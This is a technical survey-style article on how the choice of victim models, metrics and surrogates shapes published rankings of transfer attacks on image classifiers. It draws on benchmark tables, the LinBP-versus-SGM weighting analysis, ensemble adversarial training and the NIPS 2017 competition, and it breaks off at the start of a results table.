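# Choosing victim models for evaluating transfer attacks on image classifiers

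## Surrogates, victims and what a transfer claim says

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues described such images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found that a relatively large fraction of those made against one network also fooled networks trained from scratch with a different number of layers or different initial weights, and even networks trained on separate data. A transfer attack exploits this by making adversarial images on a network the attacker can inspect and using them against one the attacker cannot.

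Researchers have proposed many ways to make adversarial images transfer more often between networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, collected more than a hundred. A paper that proposes such a method reports how often its images fool a small set of test networks. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this usual measure of success is "highly contingent on the choice of target models".

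### How a transfer attack runs

The surrogate model is the network the attacker uses to make the images. Some papers call it the source or substitute model. A victim model, also called a target model, is a network on which the finished images are tested. A study's victim panel is the set of victims for which it reports results.

The attacker first obtains a surrogate, often a published network from the internet. For each image, the attacker computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the surrogate's loss, a number that grows as the network moves away from the correct label. The attacker shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and usually repeats this several times. The attacker then sends the finished image to the victim, without having been able to learn from the victim's answers beforehand. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), who sorted 164 attacks in *SoK* by what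 the attacker knows and can do, consider this lack of interaction the hardest setting. They give the example of a malware author who cannot query the detector that the malware must get past. They say success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim, at least in its boundaries between classes, and on how well the attack finds changes that also work on other models.

The attacker usually knows something about the victim. According to *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), nearly all recent work assumes that the surrogate learned from the same training data as the victim, or that the attacker can train on that data. The victim's architecture, parameters and pre-processing stay hidden. Pre-processing means the resizing and cropping that a deployed classifier applies to an incoming picture, and many earlier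 evaluations left it out. When Li and colleagues included it, the victims' average accuracy on one set of adversarial images rose from 86.16% to 87.79%, making them look slightly less vulnerable, as one would expect. Wang and colleagues add a similar caution about file formats. Several studies test images held in memory as floating-point numbers, whereas a real attacker has to save a picture as a PNG or JPG.

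A perturbation budget limits how much the altered image may differ from the original. The most common kind caps the change to each colour value, which in an ordinary 8-bit image is a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 16/255 allows each value to change by at most 16 steps, about 6% of the full range. A budget of 8/255 allows 8 steps, about 3%, which Li and colleagues consider almost imperceptible, and 4/255 allows 4 steps, less than 2%.

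The success rate of a transfer attack depends heavily on the perturbation budget. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), images from a conventionally trained surrogate fooled a ResNet-50 victim 54.3% of the time at 4/255, 79.9% at 8/255 and 92.8% at 16/255. A large budget can also hide differences between victims. The rates on four victims ranged from 42.3% to 70.7% at 4/255, but only from 90.6% to 98.6% at 16/255.

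### Networks and attacks

Most victims belong to one of two broad kinds. The first is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image and builds larger patterns from local ones. VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and Inception networks are all of this kind. ResNets and DenseNets add skip connections, which carry a signal past a block of layers, while Inception networks run filters of several sizes side by side.

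A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Self-attention lets each patch use information from any other, however far apart they are. ViT is the basic form, DeiT needs less training data, and Swin computes attention within shifting windows. In a name such as ViT-S/16, the S gives the model's size and the 16 gives the patch width in pixels.

Eight attacks recur in studies of transfer:

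- I-FGSM takes repeated small steps, each in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. It extends FGSM, the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).
- PGD works in nearly the same way, typically from a random starting point within the budget.
- MI-FGSM adds momentum, a running memory of earlier steps that steadies the direction.
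- DI randomly resizes and pads the picture before each step.
- TI looks for a change that still works when the picture shifts by a few pixels.
- SGM gives extra weight to the part of the gradient that arrives through skip connections.
- LinBP computes the gradient as though some of the surrogate's non-linear operations were absent.
- LGV trains the surrogate further, collects the slightly different networks that appear along the way, and attacks those.

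I-FGSM and PGD are the plain methods, and the other six are designed to keep the images from fitting the surrogate too closely. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows why this is needed, since I-FGSM fooled its ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.6% of images but a ViT on only 7.5%. SGM and LinBP also depend on the surrogate's architecture, so they can't be used with every network. Researchers still use several of these attacks as baselines despite their age. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) includes PGD, MI, DI, TI and SGM among its twelve, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

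### The transfer rate and the panel mean

Write $x_i^{a,s}$ for the image that attack $a$ produces from picture $i$ on surrogate $s$, $y_i$ for the correct label, and $f_v$ for victim $v$. The transfer rate is the share of images that the victim gets wrong:

$$T(a,s,v) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[f_v(x_i^{a,s}) \neq y_i\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Any wrong label counts as a success, so the attack is untargeted. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DeCoWA, an attack that warps the image while computing gradients, fooled a VGG-16 victim 98.7% of the time when untargeted and 20.7% when targeted, even though the targeted attack used many more steps.

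The set $D$ in the denominator varies from study to study. Wang and colleagues count every adversarial image, so images the victim would have misclassified anyway add to the attack's score. Gu and colleagues define the rate only over images that fooled the surrogate, as do Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses 500 samples that every surrogate and target system handles correctly before the attack. Li and colleagues start from 5,000 images that all their victims classify correctly and report the victims' accuracy after the attack, so a low figure means a strong attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also reports accuracy.

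Rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, and the gap can be large. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM fooled its own surrogate on only 49.2% of the 1,000 pictures, so Gu and colleagues' definition would exclude about half of the 1,000 from the calculation.

For a panel $V$, the panel mean is a weighted sum over victims:

$$M(a,s) = \sum_{v \in V} w_v\,T(a,s,v), \qquad w_v \geq 0, \quad \sum_{v \in V} w_v = 1$$

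A plain average gives every victim the weight $1/|V|$, so architecture families with more models in the panel get more total weight. In a panel of six convolutional networks and two transformers, the convolutional networks get three quarters of the weight.

A transfer matrix lists the rates before averaging. The figures in this one are invented. Both attacks use the same surrogate, a convolutional network R. The asterisk marks the white-box entry, where the victim is the surrogate.

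| Attack | R (surrogate) | Convolutional victim C1 | Convolutional victim C2 | Transformer victim V1 | Mean without R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100%* | 62% | 48% | 10% | 40% |
| B | 96%* | 50% | 40% | 24% | 38% |

The white-box entry measures how well the attack works on a network to which the attacker has full access, so it doesn't measure transfer. Some published averages still include it. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM averages 27.7% over thirteen columns, one of which is the surrogate; without that column, its average falls to 21.7%. MEF, the strongest gradient-based attack in the same table, only drops from 77.5% to 75.7%. Nearly every attack scores close to 100% on its own surrogate, so including that entry raises the averages of weak attacks most and narrows the gap between weak and strong attacks.

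### What the mean can support

Papers use a panel mean to support three different claims: that one attack beats another, that an attack threatens models in use, and that models of some type resist transfer. A panel can be adequate for one of these claims and useless for the others.

A comparison between attacks places the fewest requirements on the victim panel. The absolute transfer rates need not mean much, provided that both attacks are tested on the same victims with the same surrogate, budget and images. The surrogate matters because, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* points out, a high transfer rate can be due mostly to the choice of surrogate rather than the attack. The comparison also needs held-out victims, which the designers did not use while tuning their method.

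Even then, the claim is limited to the panel. In the invented matrix, attack A leads B by two points on average but loses to it by 14 points on the transformer. If the transformer gets half the weight and each convolutional victim a quarter, A's mean becomes 32.5% and B's 34.5%. If A had led on every victim, no choice of weights could have reversed the order, and the claim that A is better would have been much stronger.

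The claim that an attack threatens models in use depends on how high its success rate is, and therefore on whether the victims represent the models people deploy. Li and colleagues argue that an engineer may pick any of a wide range of networks, so an attacker who does not know which one will want images that work on all of them. Their panel therefore includes older and newer convolutional networks, vision transformers and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The Inception panel, the set of Inception and residual networks common since 2018, contains no transformers.

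Ideally, the weights $w_v$ would reflect actual use. Li and colleagues chose networks they consider popular, all from timm, an open-source collection of models. This is a sensible proxy, but popularity among researchers may not match what companies run. The mean can also mislead, because an attacker targeting one particular service faces a single victim, and an average of 40% can include 62% on one network and 10% on another. The claim also relies on the generous assumption about shared training data, which may well fail for a commercial system trained on private pictures.

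A claim that some victims resist transfer attacks better than others has to rest on the separate columns of the matrix, because a mean over victims hides the differences between them. It also needs results from more than one surrogate. Yu and colleagues made images with PGD on a ResNet-50 and found that they fooled DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, 49.04% of the time and the transformer ViT-S/16 only 3.82% of the time. With the same attack on a different transformer, ViT-B/16, the rate was 57.58% on ViT-S/16 and 11.40% on DenseNet-121, so the low rate on ViT-S/16 reflected the pairing of surrogate and victim rather than a general robustness of transformers.

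One victim of each type is also not enough. In the same experiment with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the rates on seven transformers ranged from 1.02% for the large ViT-L/16 to 8.16% for the small DeiT-T/16, an eightfold difference within one type. A study of resistance therefore needs several victims of each type, and surrogates of each type. If ResNet-50 is the only surrogate, the study cannot distinguish a victim that resists attack from one that merely differs from ResNet-50.

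## How the make-up of a panel decides which attack ranks first

The ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 rates at the end of the last section come from a larger experiment by Yu and colleagues. They tested whether the accepted ranking of attacks, which researchers had established mostly on convolutional networks (CNNs), holds for other kinds of victims. It did not, and the published tables are detailed enough to work out how much a panel has to change before two attacks swap places.

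### Twelve attacks on eighteen victims

The panel had 18 victims of four types: four CNNs, seven transformers, four spiking networks and three dynamic networks. The units of a spiking network emit a pulse only when their accumulated input reaches a threshold. A dynamic network uses more computation on some images than on others. The three in this study first process a low-resolution copy of the image and, if the prediction isn't confident enough, go on to smaller regions at full resolution.

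Seven of the 18 models also served as surrogates: the CNNs VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, and the transformers ViT-B/16, DeiT-B/16 and Swin-B. The 5,000 test images came from the validation set of the 1,000-class ImageNet collection and were chosen from those that all seven surrogates classified correctly. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and PGD took 40 steps of 2/255. As before, the transfer rate counts only images that fooled the surrogate.

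PGD, TI, DI, SGM, LinBP and the momentum attack MI have already appeared above. The other six were:

- NI, which computes the gradient a little ahead of the current position.
- VMI, which corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points.
- ILA, which enlarges the change at a chosen middle layer of the surrogate.
- IR, which penalises interactions between different parts of the perturbation.
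- SE and PNA, which work only on vision transformers.

Only PGD, TI, DI, MI, NI and VMI run on every surrogate. LinBP runs on ResNet-50 alone. The study therefore offers no single league table of twelve attacks, only separate rankings for each surrogate, and these disagree from one type of victim to the next. The authors list three pairings in which a change of victims reverses the order:

| Surrogate | Order on some victims | Order on others |
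|---|---|---|
| The four CNNs | CNNs and transformers: IR beats MI and NI | Spiking and dynamic networks: MI and NI beat IR |
| ResNet-50 | CNNs and spiking networks: LinBP beats SGM | Transformers: SGM beats LinBP |
| DenseNet-121 | CNNs and spiking networks: ILA beats SGM | Transformers and dynamic networks: SGM beats ILA |

In a fourth case, the victims stay the same and the surrogate changes. Against transformers, TI beats plain PGD when the surrogate is ResNet-50 but loses to it when the surrogate is a transformer.

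The denominator does not explain the reversal for IR. IR fooled its own ResNet-50 surrogate on only 92.84% of pictures, and the study drops the failures from the count. Even if IR had also failed against every victim on the dropped pictures, its average would fall only from 59.3% to 55.1% on the other three CNNs and from 9.9% to 9.2% on the transformers, still ahead of MI's 52.2% and 8.1%.

TI's rank changed the most. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it came last of nine attacks on the three other CNNs, averaging 28.8% compared with 34.0% for plain PGD. On the three dynamic networks it came first, with 26.0%. Part of this change is due to the confidence threshold that controls when a dynamic network stops processing an image. The reported results are for the threshold at which most attacks did worst, but TI was an exception. So a victim's settings, as well as its architecture, can affect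 a ranking.

The effect of adding the transformer attack SE depended on the victim. It raised PGD's rate on VGG-16 from 16.96% to 30.24%, but on ViT-L/16 and Swin-B it lowered the rate for all five attacks that Yu and colleagues combined it with. These results contradict their statement that SE and PNA, another transformer attack, both improve transfer to all victims.

In the 2023 study, the best of the nine attacks from ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on only 13.40% of images, and the authors concluded that earlier work had overestimated transfer. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the OPS attack fooled a ViT on 90.6% of images, again from a ResNet-50 at 16/255. The two studies use different denominators and numbers of steps, but these differences can hardly explain so large a gap. For targeted attacks, Yu and colleagues found rates near zero on most victims. *Shared Vulnerabilities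 in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, which tested only adversarially trained networks, also found almost no transfer for targeted attacks at a budget of 4/255.

### The point at which LinBP loses its lead

LinBP and SGM make a clean comparison, because both change how the gradient travels back through the surrogate and both ran on the same ResNet-50. These are their average transfer rates for each type of victim, without the surrogate:

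| Victims | LinBP | SGM | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 other CNNs | 80.0% | 70.8% | LinBP by 9.2 points |
| 4 spiking networks | 82.9% | 68.7% | LinBP by 14.2 points |
| 3 dynamic networks | 23.3% | 23.6% | SGM by 0.3 points |
| 7 transformers | 11.4% | 16.3% | SGM by 4.9 points |

LinBP wins on each of the three CNNs and SGM on each of the seven transformers, matching the averages for those groups. The 0.3-point lead on the dynamic networks is effectively a tie, because two tables in the paper give rates that differ by much more than that for the same pairing (15.46% and 12.68% for TI from ViT-B/16 on one of these networks).

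Now take a panel of CNNs and transformers only, and let $w$ be the total weight of the CNNs. LinBP's mean is $80.0w + 11.4(1-w)$ and SGM's is $70.8w + 16.3(1-w)$. The two are equal when LinBP's advantage on the CNNs, multiplied by their weight, equals SGM's advantage on the transformers, multiplied by theirs:

$$9.2\,w = 4.9\,(1-w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{4.9}{9.2+4.9} \approx 0.35$$

LinBP ranks first if CNNs carry more than about 35% of the weight in the average; otherwise SGM does. In an unweighted average, the CNNs' weight is their share of the models. With three CNNs and five transformers of average difficulty, that share is 37.5% and LinBP ranks first. Adding a sixth transformer, with the same attacks and images, lowers it to 33.3%, and SGM ranks first.

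A plain mean also favours differences on easy victims, because even a large proportional improvement adds few points where success rates are low. SGM's 4.9-point lead on the transformers means 43% more successful images than LinBP, while LinBP's 9.2-point lead on the CNNs means only 13% more than SGM. An author who cares about hard victims could reasonably look at ratios as well, though these become unstable as the rates approach zero.

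Some conclusions from the same table don't depend on the weights. LinBP and SGM each beat plain PGD on all 17 victims, so any panel drawn from these networks would rank both above PGD. But a paper's claim that one good attack is better than another can depend on the panel. LinBP had the highest rate of the nine attacks on seven victims, SGM on another seven, TI on two and DI on one.

### Three ways to summarise the panel

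Yu and colleagues proposed three scores to replace an average over CNNs. For the first, they merge all 18 victims into one combined classifier and measure how often an adversarial image fools it. For the second, they count how many of the 18 each image fools and average the counts. The third is the share of images that fool all 18. The results for ResNet-50 as the surrogate include these:

| Attack | Combined model fooled | Average number of victims fooled | All 18 fooled |
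|---|---|---|---|
| SGM | 21.62% | 7.74 | 1.22% |
| DI | 14.24% | 7.01 | 0.68% |
| LinBP | 13.44% | 8.29 | 0.52% |
| PGD | 2.68% | 4.22 | 0.10% |

LinBP leads on the number of victims, and SGM leads on the other two scores. All three scores use the same 18 victims, so even with the panel fixed, an author can change which attack ranks first by choosing a different score.

The count is really the plain mean in another unit. Over a common set of images, the average number of victims fooled equals the sum of the separate transfer rates:

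$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\sum_{v\in V}\mathbf{1}\left[f_v(x_i)\neq y_i\right] = \sum_{v\in V}T(a,s,v) = |V|\,M(a,s)$$

Here $M$ is the mean with equal weights. Adding up LinBP's 18 published rates gives 8.21 victims, close to the 8.29 in the table, and SGM's rates give 7.72 against 7.74. The count therefore depends on head counts as much as the mean does. It also includes the surrogate, which adds almost one victim to every attack's total.

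The all-18 score counts a success only when an adversarial image fools all 18 victims, so it can never exceed the lowest rate in the row. That rate is 2.74% for LinBP and 4.78% for SGM, both on ViT-L/16. Adding a victim can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so scores from panels of different sizes are not comparable. An author could make any attack look ineffective by adding one very robust network.

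The highest all-18 score in the study is 5.56%, or about 278 of the 5,000 images, for DI on ViT-B/16. The highest for a CNN surrogate is 1.22%, or about 61 images, for SGM on ResNet-50. The count for LinBP is about 26. For most attacks from Inception-v3 it is between two and six, which is far too few to rank the attacks.

The combined model is harder to interpret, partly because the paper describes it in two ways. In the introduction, it averages the victims' logits, the raw class scores that a network produces before converting them to probabilities. In the section that defines the scores, it averages the probabilities. The choice can decide whether an image counts as a success. Suppose that, with two possible labels, one victim gives the wrong label a probability of 99.9% and two others each give the correct label 80%. The average probability of the correct label is about 53%, so the attack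 fails. With logits, the first victim's score is 6.9 higher for the wrong label, while the other two victims' scores are each 1.4 higher for the correct one. The wrong label then has the higher average, so the attack succeeds. Unlike probabilities, logits have no upper limit, so one very confident network can outweigh several others.

An untargeted attack is also at a disadvantage against any combined model, because the victims it fools may predict different wrong labels, while those it fails to fool all predict the correct one. Seven resistant transformers could then outweigh eleven fooled networks. This may be why LinBP does so much worse than SGM on the combined model even though it fools more victims on average, but confirming this would require the predictions on individual images.

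ILA's rank also depends on which score is used. With Inception-v3 as the source model, it fools the most victims on average, 5.52, but ranks third from last on the combined model.

One entry for Inception-v3 looks misprinted. The paper lists VMI at 3.38% on the combined model, an average of 0.06 victims fooled, and 1.40% for all 18 victims. The last two figures contradict each other, because if 1.40% of images fool all 18 victims, the average must be at least $0.014 \times 18 = 0.25$. The surrogate alone should also add nearly one to the average. Reordered as 1.40%, 3.38 and 0.06%, the numbers would fit well beside MI's entry of 2.28%, 4.04 and 0.10%. Until the table is corrected, it is not reliable evidence that VMI leads for that surrogate.

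### A broad panel has weights too

The 18 victims are more varied than any set of CNNs, and Yu and colleagues describe their combined model as a less biased target. But the four types are closely related. Yu and colleagues made the spiking networks by converting CNNs, and the dynamic networks also run on CNNs. Together with the four ordinary CNNs, these account for 11 of the 18 victims, and so for 61% of the weight in a plain average.

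The choice of victims changes whether LinBP or SGM ranks first. On the three CNNs and seven transformers, SGM has the higher plain mean, 32.6% to 32.0%. Over all 17 victims other than the surrogate, LinBP leads by 42.4% to 39.5%. That lead depends on the four spiking networks. Without them, SGM leads by 30.6% to 30.0%.

The four spiking networks come from only two architectures, VGG-16 and ResNet-34, each converted in two ways. They make up 22% of the panel, which would be hard to defend as an estimate of what people deploy. Weighting the four types of victim equally would not help, because it would raise the spiking networks' share to a quarter. Weighting by family would first require deciding what counts as a family.

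The CNN a spiking network was converted from doesn't fully predict how attacks will rank on it either. Rankings on the spiking networks and the CNNs agree on LinBP and SGM but differ on IR and MI. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI beats IR by 70.3% to 60.2% on the spiking networks, but IR beats MI on the CNNs. The authors suspect that small changes in the input can greatly alter a spiking unit's output, which would explain why nearly every attack does well on these networks. A study of spiking hardware would have good reason to include all four spiking networks, but four seem too many for a general ranking of attacks, since they come from only two architectures.

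The panel also has no adversarially trained or purified victims, and the authors acknowledge that it lacks capsule networks and vision-language models.

### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues does include defended victims, and it covers far more attacks. Its default surrogate is ResNet-50, and it reports 13 columns of results. Four are CNNs: ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. Four are transformers: ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. The remaining five are defences:

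- AT is an adversarially trained network.
- HGD and NRP use a trained network to clean the picture before classification.
- RS, short for randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the picture and takes a vote.
- DiffPure adds noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

The test set has 1,000 images. The budget is again 16/255, but untargeted attacks take only ten steps of 1.6/255. Most attacks that alter something other than the gradient update run on top of MI-FGSM, so they share the same baseline. Attacks designed for transformers use ViT instead of the default surrogate, ensemble attacks use all four CNNs, and a few methods train their own surrogate.

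Two attacks from this benchmark show how testing against defences can favour a different attack than testing against ordinary victims. Both use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. P2FA disturbs the internal features that matter most to the surrogate's decision, then translates the disturbance back into pixels. GRA averages gradients from points around the current image and takes smaller steps where the gradient's sign keeps flipping.

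| Victims | P2FA | GRA |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 97.9% | 84.6% |
| ViT | 43.7% | 46.3% |
| DiffPure | 22.2% | 41.3% |
| Average of 3 CNNs, without the surrogate | 93.2% | 83.3% |
| Average of 4 transformers | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| Average of 5 defences | 48.8% | 56.6% |
| Published average of 13 columns | 69.3% | 67.9% |

P2FA wins on the published average, and leaving out the surrogate's column hardly changes its margin. GRA wins on ViT and on every defence except NRP. By the same calculation as before, GRA takes the overall lead once defences carry just over half the weight. The benchmark gives them 42%, since they are five of its 12 victims. Adding one more defence that behaved like DiffPure would put GRA ahead, and so would removing VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2.

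Some of the gaps on individual victims are stronger evidence than others. On 1,000 pictures, two rates near 45% from independent samples would differ by about two points through chance alone, so GRA's 2.6-point lead on ViT is weak evidence. Both attacks used the same pictures, which probably reduces the chance variation, but one can't tell by how much without results for each picture. The gaps of 19 points on DiffPure and 13 points on VGG-16 are far larger than chance would be expected to produce. It is safe to conclude that P2FA is stronger against ordinary CNNs and GRA against most of these defences, but not which is better against a plain ViT.

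Wang and colleagues would object to comparing P2FA with GRA, since they put the two attacks in different categories and advise comparing attacks within a category. An attacker could also combine techniques from several categories. Their advice makes sense for judging whether a new idea improves on similar ones, but an attacker choosing between two finished methods still has to compare across categories.

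Rankings can also reverse within a category. The benchmark classes both LinBP and SGM as model-related attacks, and their order again depends on the type of victim. LinBP averages 72.1% on the three CNNs against 64.9% for SGM, while SGM leads on the four transformers by 33.9% to 30.7%. Apart from VGG-16 and Inception-v3, these victims differ from those in the 2023 study, and both attacks now include momentum, so the agreement is good evidence that the pattern is not peculiar to one panel. The pattern is less uniform this time, since the two attacks tie on ViT and LinBP leads on Visformer. Over all 13 columns they score 46.6% and 46.5%, a difference of six predictions in 13,000.

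An average can also hide a technique's effect on individual victims. Adding TI to MI-FGSM raises the published mean only from 38.3% to 38.8%, but it raises the rate on DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3% and lowers the rate on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%. TI would therefore look harmful on a panel without defences and might look indispensable on a panel of purified victims.

Unequal computation can also change the order of attacks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples*, tested 23 attacks against nine defences on 5,000 ImageNet pictures and found that the best attack against one defence may not be the best against another. They also found that, in earlier comparisons, several newer attacks that transform the picture averaged the gradient over many altered copies, while DI and TI used only one. When Zhao and colleagues gave every attack in that group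 the same number of copies, DI, the oldest, beat all its successors. The number of copies also differs in the 2026 benchmark, where DI averages 49.6% and DEM, which extends DI by averaging over several differently resized copies, reaches 68.1%. Before attributing a change of order to the panel, a reader should check that the attacks had similar amounts of computation.

Among the attacks in the benchmark that transform the picture, OPS ranks first under any weighting of the 12 victims because it has the highest rate on every one, from 60.9% on the adversarially trained network to 98.8% on VGG-16. The caution about computation still applies. Outside that group, DRA, which first retrains the surrogate, has a lower average than OPS (86.4% to 91.2%) but is the better choice against two defences. It beats OPS by 70.8% to 60.9% on the adversarially trained network and by 85.7% to 69.4% on randomised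 smoothing.

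## The Inception panel of 2017–2018 and why it lasted

The Inception panel also combines ordinary and defended victims, with four ordinary CNNs and three trained on both clean and adversarial images. But all seven are older than ViT, which appeared in 2020.

| Victim | Type | First described |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Ordinary | December 2015 |
| Inception-v4 | Ordinary | February 2016 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Ordinary, an Inception network with skip connections | February 2016 |
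| ResNet-v2, with 101 or 152 layers | Ordinary | March 2016 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | Inception-v3 after ensemble adversarial training | 2017 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | Inception-v3 after ensemble adversarial training | 2017 |
| IncRes-v2ens | Inception-ResNet-v2 after ensemble adversarial training | 2017 |

The defended networks come from a paper on training methods. The images usually paired with them come from a competition, whose winners put the seven networks in one table.

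### Ensemble adversarial training

Adversarial training adds adversarial images to a network's training data. In 2017, making strong ones for a dataset as large as ImageNet took a lot of computation, so researchers made them with a single gradient step. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this method can fail. The images are generated from the network being trained, so its loss on them can fall either because the network becomes robust or because its loss surface becomes so sharply curved around each picture that a single gradient step no longer produces a strong adversarial image. The second outcome is called gradient masking.

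An Inception-v3 trained in this way misclassified 26.6% of single-step adversarial images made on itself, but 36.3% of those made on an ordinary Inception-v4. When the attacker took a small random step before the gradient step, the error on images made on the Inception-v3 rose to 64.8%.

Ensemble adversarial training avoids this by making some of the images on networks that don't change:

1. Take two or three networks already trained on ordinary pictures and freeze them.
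2. For each batch of 16 pictures, choose a source at random, either the network in training or one of the frozen ones.
3. Replace half of the batch with adversarial images made in one step on that source.
4. Update the network in training on the mixed batch, and leave the frozen networks as they are.

The single step is a variant of FGSM that moves towards the label the source finds least likely, $y_{LL}$:

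$$x^{adv} = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(h(x), y_{LL})\right)$$

Here $h$ is the source model, $L$ is its loss and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The frozen networks never change, so the network being trained cannot weaken the adversarial images they produce.

The frozen networks only supply training images and take no part in classification, so Inc-v3ens3 and its relatives are single networks, not ensembles. The 3 and 4 in the names seem to be the number of sources of adversarial images, including the network being trained. This fits the paper's figures, in which a third of the adversarial images for Inc-v3ens3 and a quarter for Inc-v3ens4 are made on the network being trained.

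Tramèr and colleagues tested their networks on 10,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/256. They ran five attacks on each of three surrogates not used in training (Inception-v4, ResNet-v1-50 and ResNet-v2-101) and on the three combined. The last column gives the worst result of these 20 tests.

| Network | Frozen networks used in training | Error on clean pictures | Worst error under transfer |
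|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary | – | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Inception-v3, single-step adversarial training | – | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Inc-v3ens3 | Inception-v3, ResNet-v2-50 | 23.6% | 34.0% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | Inception-v3, ResNet-v2-50, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 24.2% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary | – | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, single-step adversarial training | – | 19.8% | 34.5% |
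| IncRes-v2ens | Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.2% | 27.0% |

These errors include pictures that the network misclassifies even without an attack. The strongest transfer attack added 6.8 percentage points to the error rate of IncRes-v2ens, compared with 24.8 for the normally trained network with the same architecture.

The defence was meant to stop only attackers who could neither inspect nor query the network. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that multi-step attacks still succeeded when run directly on their networks, but argued that this mattered only if such attacks transferred reliably. In their tests, multi-step attacks did not transfer reliably, and single-step FGSM produced the strongest transferred images.

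They also gave a theoretical guarantee, with a condition attached. In simplified form, for a network $h$ trained on $N$ adversarial images from attacks $\mathcal{A}_{train}$ and then facing a new attack $\mathcal{A}^*$, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\left|\hat R(h,\mathcal{A}_{train}) - R(h,\mathcal{A}^*)\right| \;\leq\; \mathrm{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{train},\mathcal{A}^*) + 2R_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

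The left side is the gap between the average training loss and the expected loss under the new attack. $R_N$ measures how flexible this class of networks is, and both it and the last term shrink as $N$ grows. The discrepancy, $\mathrm{disc}$, measures how differently the old and new attacks affect networks. It is the average, over the training attacks, of the largest change in any two networks' rate of agreement when the new attack replaces the old one. More training data does not reduce this term, and if the new attack differs enough from the training attacks, the bound becomes too loose to guarantee anything.

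### The NIPS 2017 competition

Other people soon attacked IncRes-v2ens. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers wanted independent teams to test each other's work, since a new attack can look strong just because its author implemented the opposing defence badly.

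Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Attacks had to work on unknown classifiers without querying them, under a perturbation budget that varied at random between batches of images, from 4/255 to 16/255. An untargeted attack's score was the share of image and defence pairs in which it caused an error, which is its mean success rate over a panel of roughly a hundred equally weighted victims.

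The ranking depended on the choice of score here too. The winning untargeted attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 77.7% for the runner-up. But the winner's success rate against its most difficult defence was only 13.6%, while the runner-up's lowest rate was 34.1%.

The defences were also not all independent of one another. IncRes-v2ens won the first development round, where it classified 95.3% of the adversarial images correctly. Its creators then published it, and by their account most of the final submissions built on it. The mean therefore gave a great deal of weight to one network and its variants.

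The network, entered without a defence as a baseline, finished 56th in the final round. Its accuracy averaged 77.3% but fell to 1.9% against the strongest attack. By then teams could download the network and craft adversarial images directly against it, so the 1.9% is weak evidence about transfer. One team randomly altered each image before passing it to the same network, and this defence's accuracy never fell below 53.6%, the highest minimum of any defence.

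The competition also produced a set of images that researchers still use. The organisers collected pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave 1,000 to the teams for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final. Later papers used the 1,000 development images as a test set, and so lost the separation between development and testing.

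The competition pictures are easy to classify, which Tramèr and colleagues say was intentional. IncRes-v2ens classified 97.9% of the clean ones correctly, compared with 79.8% of ordinary ImageNet test pictures.

### The table by the competition's winners

Dong, Liao and colleagues won both attack tracks with MI-FGSM, the momentum attack, which they published in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). For the untargeted track they combined eight surrogates. Seven of these became the panel in their paper, a fixed and public set of victims, whereas the victims in the competition had been unknown. The eighth was another adversarially trained Inception-v3. (The paper lists the 152-layer ResNet-v2 among the eight, while Kurakin and colleagues list the 101-layer version.)

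Each of the four ordinary networks took a turn as the surrogate. These are the transfer rates when it was Inception-v3, at a budget of 16/255 and with ten steps for the two iterative attacks:

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-v2-152 | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
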